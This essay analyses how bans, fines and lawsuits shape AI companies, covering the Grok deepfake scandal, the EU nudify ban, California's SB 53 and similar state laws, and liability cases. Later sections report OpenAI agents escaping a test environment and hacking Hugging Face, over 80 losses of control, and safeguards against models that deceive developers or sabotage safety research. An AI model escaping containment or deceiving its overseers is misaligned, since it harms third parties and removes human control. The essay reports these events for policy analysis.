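- January 21 to February 1: the Philippines, Malaysia and finally Indonesia lifted their blocks after X promised or introduced safeguards. Indonesia did so conditionally and kept the option of blocking Grok again.

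Limiting the feature to paying users made the images more expensive and tied each request to a payment account, which must have deterred some people. But it also meant that X was now selling the feature its critics wanted it to remove. The pressure continued, and the safeguards came five days later.

The blocks probably contributed to that decision, but it is hard to say how much. Indonesia and Malaysia probably bring xAI little subscription revenue. The UK and the EU are worth more, and British ministers were openly threatening X at the time. As with Italy's suspension of ChatGPT, the risk that other countries would follow may have mattered more than the markets X had already lost. Removing the feature also cost little compared with losing access to several countries.

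Like Italy with its order, the three countries used the blocks to obtain changes and then let the service return. No study appears to have measured how many people there got around the blocks, but as in Italy, evasion matters less when the aim is to change the service.

### What changed at X

Using keywords, ISD counted over 428,000 posts on X between November 2025 and April 1, 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most appeared between the end of December and January 11. Requests then fell steeply, but users still posted about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March, even though Grok seemed to have stopped carrying them out.

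Requests had already peaked when X added its safeguards on January 14, so the safeguards explain the refusals better than they explain the drop in requests. The payment requirement may have caused the drop, or interest may have faded as news coverage moved on. ISD found that the peak coincided with the height of media attention, and public outcry advertises a feature as well as creating pressure to remove it.

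In late March, ISD could still find sexualized pictures on X that Grok had made in December. In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of non-consensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's own website. Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

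ISD and Wired looked at different places, so their findings can both be right. X seems to have shut down the public abuse, in which a woman saw the fake appear under her own photograph, but some abuse continued on a separate website that fewer people see. This displacement within one company still reduces the harm. ISD found that many of the people making these requests wanted to humiliate the woman in front of others, which is harder on a site she may never visit.

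The official inquiries have been much slower than the country blocks. Ofcom can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. In an October 14 update, nine months after opening the Grok case, Ofcom (2026) still described it as an investigation. The UK's data protection regulator is running a parallel investigation.

The European Commission opened its own inquiry on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU law that requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle, writing on December 3, treats the inquiry as undecided. Her study found that X did not assess Grok in any of the three annual risk reports it had filed. One report classified the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a low risk. She argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X's service or closely connected to it.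 If the Commission accepts that argument, platforms will find it harder to leave their AI tools out of these reports.

Neither inquiry has led to a reported fine. According to Clubic, SpaceX, which now owns xAI, put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing. That figure covers lawsuits as well as regulatory action, so it does not show how much the company expects to pay in fines.

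### The EU ban

The Grok scandal also led to a new law. Members of the European Parliament made a ban on nudify tools a condition for agreeing to a package that otherwise mostly delayed and simplified the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. Parliament passed the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. The ban took effect on December 2, 2026, with no exemption for products already on the market.

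The legal text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, prohibits AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. A second clause prohibits systems that make or alter child sexual abuse material. The rule covers providers, meaning those who put a system on the market.

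First, a provider may not offer a system whose purpose is to make such material. This covers the nudify websites.

The second covers general-purpose systems such as Grok. It applies only if making the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that does not require significant technical modification of the system, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct misuse once the provider sees it or someone reports it.

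If an ordinary photo editor undresses a person in a picture whenever a user types a plain request, the outcome is foreseeable and reproducible, so the provider breaks the law unless it has adequate safeguards. If the editor refuses such requests and a user finds a way around the filter, the provider has not necessarily broken the law, but it has to fix the gap. If a user has to retrain the model on new pictures first, the provider is probably not responsible, although that depends on what counts as a significant modification.

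*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, the official reasoning published with the law, explains what "adequate" means. Safeguards should match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Examples include cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. What a provider has to do after someone gets around its safeguards depends partly on how it released the system. A company that runs its model on its own website can do more than one that has published the model for anyone to download.

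Users have a narrower duty. They break the rule only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material, so an accidental result isn't a violation.

The law bans dedicated nudify sites outright, but for general-purpose systems it works more like the negligence rule in Shavell's analysis. That gives xAI a strong reason to keep its safeguards, because adequate ones eliminate the risk of a fine, which can reach 7% of worldwide turnover.

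The definition leaves out some of what happened in January. The recitals exclude realistic images of partial nudity that do not reveal intimate parts, and they mention clothes try-on apps as a lawful use. Many people had asked Grok to put women in bikinis. If the bikini covers the woman's intimate parts, the EU ban probably does not apply to the edit, however humiliating she finds it. Privacy or harassment laws might still apply.

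Different regulators also oversee Grok and most nudify sites. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, has sole authority over systems whose provider also built the underlying model. Grok is one such system. Most nudify sites build on openly published models made by others, so national authorities are mainly responsible for them. Some of these authorities are new, such as Ireland's AI office, which is five months old. People can also complain to the authorities or go to court themselves.

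### The case for a ban and the evidence of displacement

The strongest argument for a ban is that a dedicated nudify tool has almost no lawful use to protect. Graduated sanctions are useful when a regulator wants some of an activity to continue, as with a charge on pollution from a factory that makes something people need. A site that invites customers to undress an "ex-girlfriend" has no comparable benefit, so society loses nothing if a ban deters it too much. Some sites tell customers to upload only pictures of themselves or of people who have agreed. The law allows a real service of that kind, but only if its provider can reliably collect and demonstrate consent.

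The argument is weaker for general-purpose tools, which have many lawful uses. Before the final text was ready, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) warned that a ban could reach too far into open-source AI, and argued that providers who take suitable precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. The safeguards test addresses much of that concern, but someone who publishes a model and cannot recall it still has to guess which safeguards a regulator will consider reasonable. The Commission's draft guidelines on the ban, open for comment until January 8, 2027, may settle that question.

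The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, calls the ban rushed and says lawmakers should have used the AI Act's own procedure for reviewing its prohibitions. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another rule before the Commission had finished applying the existing ones to Grok. Her criticism is fair for X, which the Digital Services Act already covered. It applies less well to the nudify sites, most of which are far too small to fall under that law's duties for very large platforms.

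On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still online in the EU, according to research by Agora Digitale Transformation that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the sites had received over 6 million visits from the EU in October. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green member who has been targeted by deepfakes. The sites had known the date since July, and nine of them apparently saw no reason to leave, but one afternoon is too early to judge the ban.

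The only site that seemed to have gone was under Estonian law. This tied it legally to an EU country, so an authority there could act against it, or its owners could reasonably fear that one would. This is a single case, but it fits the pattern of Italy's orders against OpenAI and DeepSeek.

The Commission seems to expect that it will have to reach the others through intermediaries. On the first day, it sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about how they keep nudify tools off their services, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. Pressure on these companies may be the ban's most useful effect. Before the ban, a search engine could treat a nudify site as distasteful but legal in much of the EU. Now that the product is illegal everywhere in the EU, a company that keeps sending customers to it will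 find that harder to justify. This pressure could make the biggest difference in search results, given how visitors reach these sites.

The case for the ban survives displacement because some users won't search hard for a replacement. A committed user will find another site, a Telegram bot or a model to run at home, but a schoolboy who wants a fake nude of a classmate may not look beyond the first page of search results or the app store. Lakatos cites a Save the Children survey in Spain in which one in five young people said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them while they were a minor. If much of the harm comes from casual users, making the tools harder to find could prevent a lot of it even if the number of sites stays the same.

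None of the sources that count websites, apps and requests has yet measured whether fewer people become victims. Traffic figures cannot settle this, because they do not distinguish first-time users from regular ones or show how many people each user harms. Repeated surveys of teenagers would be better evidence, ideally with the same questions before and after the ban and in countries with no such law.

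## Graduated fines in the EU AI Act and US state laws

The EU's ban on nudify systems is part of the AI Act, which otherwise works mainly through duties and fines. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Developers that don't comply face fines, but the laws don't ban any type of product.

A company that breaks these rules mostly gains time. Testing and securing a model takes engineers and computing power, and can delay a release while competitors move ahead. OpenAI said in August 2026 that tighter security during training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

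### Four tiers of fines in Europe

The AI Act caps each fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of the company's worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the cap is the lower of the two, except under the separate rule for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* charts the maximums.

| Conduct | Maximum fine | Fines possible from |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as nudify systems | €35 million or 7% | August 2025 for the original list, December 2, 2026 for nudify systems |
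| Breaches of other duties, such as those for high-risk systems | €15 million or 3% | the date each duty starts to apply |
| False or misleading information to authorities | €7.5 million or 1% | August 2025 |
| Breaches by providers of general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% | August 2, 2026 |

National authorities handle most cases in the first three rows. The European Commission handles general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and systems like Grok, and its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to Cooley. The duties for general-purpose models started a year earlier, and the law delayed the fines to give providers time to adapt, as the law firm CMS explains.

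The Commission can fine a model provider only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently. *Article 101* of the EU AI Act lists as separate grounds for a fine refusing to hand over documents, giving misleading answers and denying access to a model for testing. The amount depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and the Commission must take into account commitments the company made under an official code of practice. If a company appeals, the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or raise the fine.

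The tiers give companies the marginal deterrence that Stigler wanted, since a company that has missed a paperwork duty still has much more to lose by selling a banned product. But the low maximum for false information weakens this. Suppose a company is selling a prohibited system and an authority asks about it. If the company answers honestly, it risks a fine of 7% of revenue. If it lies, it risks 8%, so lying pays whenever it reduces the chance of getting caught by more than an eighth. A general-purpose model provider risks 3% for the breach and another 3% for the lie, so lying pays only if it cuts the chance by more than half. (This assumes that the fines add up and that an authority that discovers the breach also discovers the lie.)

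### The postponed duties

The package that added the nudify ban also postponed the duties for high-risk systems. For AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, the duties will apply from December 2, 2027 instead of August 2, 2026. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as toys and medical devices, they will apply from August 2028 instead of August 2027. EU lawmakers postponed the duties mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

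Until then, companies can expect no penalty for breaching these duties, however large the maximum fine. The amendments took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before the original deadline, so companies that had put off preparing lost nothing. That may encourage some to wait again.

The law also gives companies a reason to launch early. If a company lawfully sells at least one unit of a high-risk system before the new deadline, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A company with an old hiring tool could therefore save money by leaving it unchanged, even if a redesign would make it fairer.

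The postponement mostly helps makers and users of specialized tools. The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, as did the duty to label deepfakes made by new systems.

### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, has been in force since January 2026. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates. It must:

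- publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally, by default every three months
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury
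- make no materially false statements about these risks or about whether it is following its framework

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

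Penalties under California's SB 53 depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. They apply only to large frontier developers. A lab with billions in funding but $100 million in revenue must still report incidents and publish a basic report on each model, but it faces no fine under the law if it fails to.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 and New York's amended RAISE Act as following California's template. The laws differ mainly in deadlines, audits and penalties for repeat violations.

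| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | not required | not required | every year from 2028 |
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

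*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the New York starting date, and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins) gives the Illinois penalties. Illinois copied New York's approach to penalties, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, New York and Illinois expressly bar private lawsuits under their laws, while California lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

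Illinois has gone furthest on detecting violations. A developer must post a summary of the auditor's findings and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to avoid upsetting the developer.

Earlier California proposals included much larger fines. A 2024 bill that the governor vetoed would have set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. SB 53 started with a maximum of $10 million, which lawmakers cut to $1 million, according to an analysis by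 the California Legislature.

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that a developer cannot avoid these laws by moving its headquarters, because they apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the state. It adds that only a handful of models now exceed the computing threshold, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Companies could still build more capable models that stay below the threshold. By January 1, 2027, and each year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions.

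### How large the fines are next to the gain

Suppose a developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could gain $100 million by releasing a model early and skipping a safety test that the law or its own framework requires. To deter the developer, the expected fine must exceed $100 million, so the chance that an authority detects the breach, proves it and collects the money must be more than $100 million divided by the fine.

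| Maximum fine | Amount | Share of revenue | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, or a first violation in New York or Illinois | $1 million | 0.003% | over 100%, so impossible |
| Later violation in New York or Illinois | $3 million | 0.01% | over 100%, so impossible |
| EU, false information | $300 million | 1% | 33% |
| EU, general-purpose models | $900 million | 3% | 11% |
| EU, prohibited practices | $2.1 billion | 7% | 5% |

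A $1 million fine is about 18 minutes of revenue for this developer. Even if California were certain to catch the violation, the developer would still gain $99 million. To cancel that gain, California would have to prove more than 100 separate violations at the maximum penalty, and it is unclear how courts would count violations.

The EU figures are more promising, but they are based on the maximum fine. If the Commission fined a general-purpose model provider a third of the maximum ($300 million), the chance of detection would have to be 33% to deter a breach. If one in three of those fines then failed in court, as Italy's fine against OpenAI did, it would have to be 50%. That is a high rate for breaches that happen inside a company, such as skipping a test.

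A $1 million fine makes more sense for the publishing duties. If a developer releases a model without the required report, anyone can see that the report is missing, so detection is almost certain. Writing the report probably costs much less than $1 million because the company has already run most of the tests. The fine is therefore large enough to make companies publish the report, but far too small to make them delay a profitable release.

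### Enforcement so far

No frontier developer appears to have been fined under the AI Act or SB 53. The Commission has had its powers over general-purpose models for only four months, and the New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force.

The first public accusation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported that the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required special safeguards to keep the model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place.

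OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a high-risk model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and there has been no public sign of a penalty since. The dispute shows that it is harder to fine companies for breaking their own promises when those promises are vague.

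A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Most of the law's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. One category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk. In the same round of changes that cut the maximum penalty, lawmakers had narrowed several categories to incidents that cause actual harm.

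In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The suit alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its internal policies, which sounds close to a violation of SB 53. But Bonta is also asking the court to order changes and make OpenAI give up the profits from its allegedly risky practices, as Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would probably have added little to those remedies.

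The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if each incident counted as a violation and drew the maximum penalty, the total would be about $80 million, less than the gain in the example above. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major lab has identified.

*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Bonta also accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Commission could fine a model provider up to 3% of revenue for withholding requested documents. SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to cooperate with an investigation, although a court can enforce a subpoena.

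### What developers changed before any fine

Most leading developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 passed, according to the law's own findings. The law's main contribution was to make following those frameworks a legal duty. A company that drops a promise must now publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among US states on published safety frameworks, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

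After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run of that training on hold. It also published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards. It did this months before California sued and without facing any fine, so the hack and the publicity around it seem likelier causes than legal penalties, though fear of tougher laws may have contributed.

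OpenAI also asked California to tighten SB 53, which it had not supported until the governor signed it. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to improve security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, who would find the cost harder to bear, but that they may be necessary anyway. OpenAI had also said that the cost of rules is harder for small companies to bear in 2025, when it was arguing for fewer state rules.

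SB 53 keeps developers' incident reports confidential, so the public cannot yet count the reported incidents. Starting in 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and the governor an anonymized annual summary. A low number of reported incidents could mean that few happened or that the law's definition excluded most of them.

### A price of doing business or a trigger for larger costs

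Critics of SB 53 think companies can treat its fines as a small cost. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law requires little, "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice". Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also points out that a company could lawfully publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. A small published fine may also lead to more violations, as the fine for late parents did in Haifa.

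Others think SB 53 works mainly by producing information. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before lawmakers decide on stricter rules. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that disclosure and incident reports leave companies room to experiment and let lawmakers base rules on demonstrated risks. A small fine may be enough to get companies to provide this information.

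The fine may also lead to larger losses. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* warns companies that they could lose goodwill among AI users as well as money. A finding that a company lied about safety could help people suing it, worry business customers and force the company to warn its investors. But if California caught 5% of such breaches, the fine and other losses would have to total $2 billion per caught breach to deter the developer in the example, nearly 7% of its annual revenue. If the state caught half of them, $200 million would be enough.

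There is no real fine to test this on yet. OpenAI did not withdraw its model after the Midas Project's accusation, but it disputed the accusation publicly, which suggests that it cared about much more than $1 million. Better detection should strengthen this effect, and bad publicity from Illinois's published audits may deter companies more than the $3 million maximum fine.

*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on November 18 for state-set safety standards, independent testing throughout training and deployment, authority to order a model shut down in an emergency, and possible limits on AI systems that design their own successors. If lawmakers adopt these proposals, California would have something like the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, which SB 53 lacks. It would still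 need penalties between a $1 million fine and a shutdown.

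## Liability for AI harm in US courts

Under SB 53, California can collect at most $1 million per violation. A company that injures people can owe far more in an ordinary lawsuit, because courts base damages on the harm. If a chatbot company expects a feature to lead to $5 million a year in damages, it has a reason to drop the feature unless the feature earns more than that. It also has a reason to adopt any safeguard that costs less than the damages it prevents.

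Liability only works if injured people can win. Three disputes with leading AI companies suggest that the prospect of damages changes what developers do, often before any court has ruled, but that it works much better for some kinds of harm than others.

### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues a company for carelessly injuring them usually has to prove four things:

- Duty: the company owed them reasonable care.
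- Breach: the company took less care than it should have.
- Causation: the injury would not have happened without the breach, and it was a foreseeable result.
- Harm: they suffered a loss of a kind that courts compensate.

A claimant must establish duty, breach, causation and harm, so the doubts about each multiply. Suppose the chances are 70% for duty, 60% for breach, 50% for causation and 95% for harm. If these are independent, the claimant wins about 20% of the time, and a company facing a $10 million claim would treat it as an expected cost of roughly $2 million. Many injured people never sue, which further lowers the expected cost of causing harm.

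Duty and causation are the hardest elements to prove in most chatbot cases. In a Florida federal court, a woman claims that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who carried out the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's defense that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. On causation, a company can argue that the user was already in distress or planning violence. Chat logs help claimants here because they preserve every message in order, and few other products leave such a complete record of what happened before an injury.

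Some claims don't require the elements that are hardest to prove. A product liability claimant can often win by showing that the product was defective, without showing that the company was careless. A state suing over deceptive advertising usually doesn't have to prove that a particular customer was harmed. Owners of registered copyrights can ask for statutory damages, a sum per work within a range fixed by law, without proving that they lost money. The largest payment by an AI company so far came from a copyright claim of this kind.

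### Anthropic and the pirated books

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, needed large numbers of well-written books for training. Judge William Alsup's 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how the company got them. In early 2021 a co-founder downloaded Books3, a pirated collection of 196,640 books. The company then took at least five million copies from the pirate library LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from another, PiLiMi, in July 2022. It could have bought books from the start, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid the "legal/practice/business slog", so piracy saved the company time as well as money.

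Three authors sued in August 2024. In June 2025 Alsup reached a different conclusion for each thing Anthropic had done with the books:

- Training language models on them was fair use, meaning lawful copying without permission.
- Buying print books, scanning them and discarding the paper was also fair use.
- Keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not.

Only the piracy claims remained, and the parties settled them for $1.5 billion before a jury could decide damages. The settlement covers 482,460 works, or about $3,100 each before fees and costs. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) notes that this is about four times the $750 that courts most often award. The possible outcomes at trial varied widely.

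| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
| $200, the bottom of the legal range | $96 million |
| $750, the usual award | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the top of the legal range | $72 billion |

Alsup's ruling put Anthropic's annual revenue at over $1 billion, so even a tenth of the maximum would have been several times that. The authors also had reasons to settle, because Anthropic was asking an appeals court to undo the class action and courts have questioned whether multi-billion-dollar statutory awards to a large class are constitutional.

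Anthropic had started to change its methods before anyone sued. The company became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", and in February 2024 it hired the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project to find another source. His team bought millions of print books, many of them second-hand. This is what the theory of liability pricing predicts. But Anthropic kept the pirated copies and agreed to destroy them only in the settlement.

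Anthropic's switch to buying used books did little for authors. In spring 2024 the company wrote to major publishers about licensing books for AI training, then let the conversations lapse. Buying used copies was simpler, but authors earn nothing from those sales. Because training itself was lawful, the lawsuit made Anthropic pay only for how it obtained the books.

Anthropic's settlement, at about $3,100 per eligible book, seems large enough to discourage piracy, except perhaps by a company that cares a lot about speed and expects to be caught rarely. If buying and scanning a used book costs $20, a company would save money by pirating it only if it put the chance of paying $3,100 below about 0.6%. However, Anthropic had downloaded over seven million copies, some of them duplicates, and the settlement pays only for books that met conditions such as timely US copyright registration. Spread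 over every copy, the $1.5 billion comes to about $214 each, which raises the break-even chance to about 9%.

The settlement frees Anthropic only from claims about past copying. Authors can still sue over what its models write, or over anything it did on or after August 25, 2025. Some objectors wanted the company to delete its models, credit its sources or adopt a licensing scheme. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who approved the settlement on July 20, 2026, said those requests went beyond its scope. Anthropic says it did not use the LibGen or PiLiMi collections to train any model it released commercially.

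The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal sets no precedent for other developers. Still, the amount is public and will probably serve as a benchmark when other authors negotiate.

Collecting the money was also cheap by the standards of US litigation, where Shavell's sources put the cost at a dollar or more for each dollar that reaches a victim. The authors' lawyers asked for $187.5 million, plus about $21 million for past and future expenses, which together made up 14% of the fund. These figures leave out Anthropic's own legal bills. The judge thought the requested fee would be a windfall and based it on the hours the lawyers had worked instead. By April 2026 owners had filed claims for 91% of the works. Few other AI harms have a list of victims, a registration number for each and a record of the downloads.

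### Chatbots and minors

Families of young people who died by suicide or were harmed in other ways have sued Character.AI, which lets users talk with invented characters, and OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had over 700 million users by September 2025. Both companies benefit when people spend more time talking to their products, and some of the heaviest users are teenagers.

| Date | Lawsuits | What the company did |
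|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | The family of Sewell Setzer III, who died at 14, sues Character.AI | Character.AI introduces measures against sexual conversations with minors on the same day |
| August 26, 2025 | The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sue OpenAI | OpenAI promises on the same day to do more for users in distress |
| September 2, 2025 | – | OpenAI announces parental controls |
| September 29, 2025 | – | OpenAI makes parental controls available to all users |
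| October 29, 2025 | Several suits pending against Character.AI | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' suits | OpenAI begins estimating which users are under 18 |

*Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (eWeek) reports the same-day changes of October 2024, and *OpenAI announces ChatGPT parental controls following family's lawsuit* (Yu, 2025) reports that OpenAI announced the controls a week after the Raine suit. Companies don't design such features in a week, so some of this work was probably under way already. The lawsuits seem to have made the companies announce the changes sooner, and perhaps finish them sooner.

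It is harder to say whether the companies were reacting to the expected damages. A wrongful-death suit also brings publicity, and regulators and lawmakers were pressing chatbot companies at the same time. A newspaper investigation without a lawsuit might have had much the same effect. But Character.AI took its more drastic step later, when it faced several suits. According to Fortune (2025), it first limited minors to two hours of chat a day, then removed open-ended chat for them by November 25, 2025. A company under threat of graduated costs thus imposed something close to a ban on one group of its users.

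OpenAI kept teenagers on ChatGPT and changed the product. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) describes tools for families, and Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen's Death* (2025) adds that parents can set hours when a child can't use the service. The company also began sending sensitive conversations to a model with stricter safeguards. *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* reported that some adults resented this because it applied to them too, though it was meant to protect other people. In January, Panzer's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (2026) reported on age estimation, which should reduce the burden on adults if it can reliably tell them from teenagers.

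Nobody appears to have measured where Character.AI's teenage users went. They can still make videos and stories with its characters, and the company introduced new age checks. But a 15-year-old who wants an AI companion can try to pass as an adult or switch to a competitor that no family has sued. Such displacement is a weakness of liability as well as of bans, because the first lawsuits tend to target the best-known company.

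The settlement amounts in these cases are also secret. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described an agreement in principle. Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026) reported that the agreement covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas and that the court filings disclosed no terms. Other chatbot companies can therefore learn less from this settlement than from Anthropic's, where the amount paid per pirated book is public.

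A common objection to relying on lawsuits is that courts are slow. The authors' case against Anthropic took 23 months from filing to final approval, and the first Character.AI case took 15 months to settle. In that time, AI companies released several generations of models. The reply is that companies respond to what they expect a court to do. Anthropic changed its source of books before the suit, and the chatbot companies acted on the day they were sued. I find this reply more convincing for big changes that a company can make cheaply than for ones that cut into its business. Character.AI took a year to move from its first restrictions to a full restriction, whereas Italy's regulator got most of what it wanted within four weeks of suspending ChatGPT.

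### The states join in

State governments have since taken up the families' complaints. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, claiming product liability, negligence and deceptive practices. Florida is seeking civil penalties and an order barring the company from collecting certain data from children under 13 without a parent's consent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia.

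Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compared the new complaints in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite OpenAI's age rating for its app and its unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Similar claims will now go before nine state courts, while many of the private suits in California have been combined into one coordinated proceeding.

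Deception is easier to prove than causation, since a state can compare a company's statements with its internal records. But liability for deception also gives companies a reason to promise less. If OpenAI had never pledged computing power to safety, the states could not accuse it of breaking the pledge. SB 53 and the similar laws in New York and Illinois partly offset this by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks.

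### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the July break-in, months after the company had paused training and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI told Boone that it had also created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. The suit is less than three weeks old and has produced no visible change.

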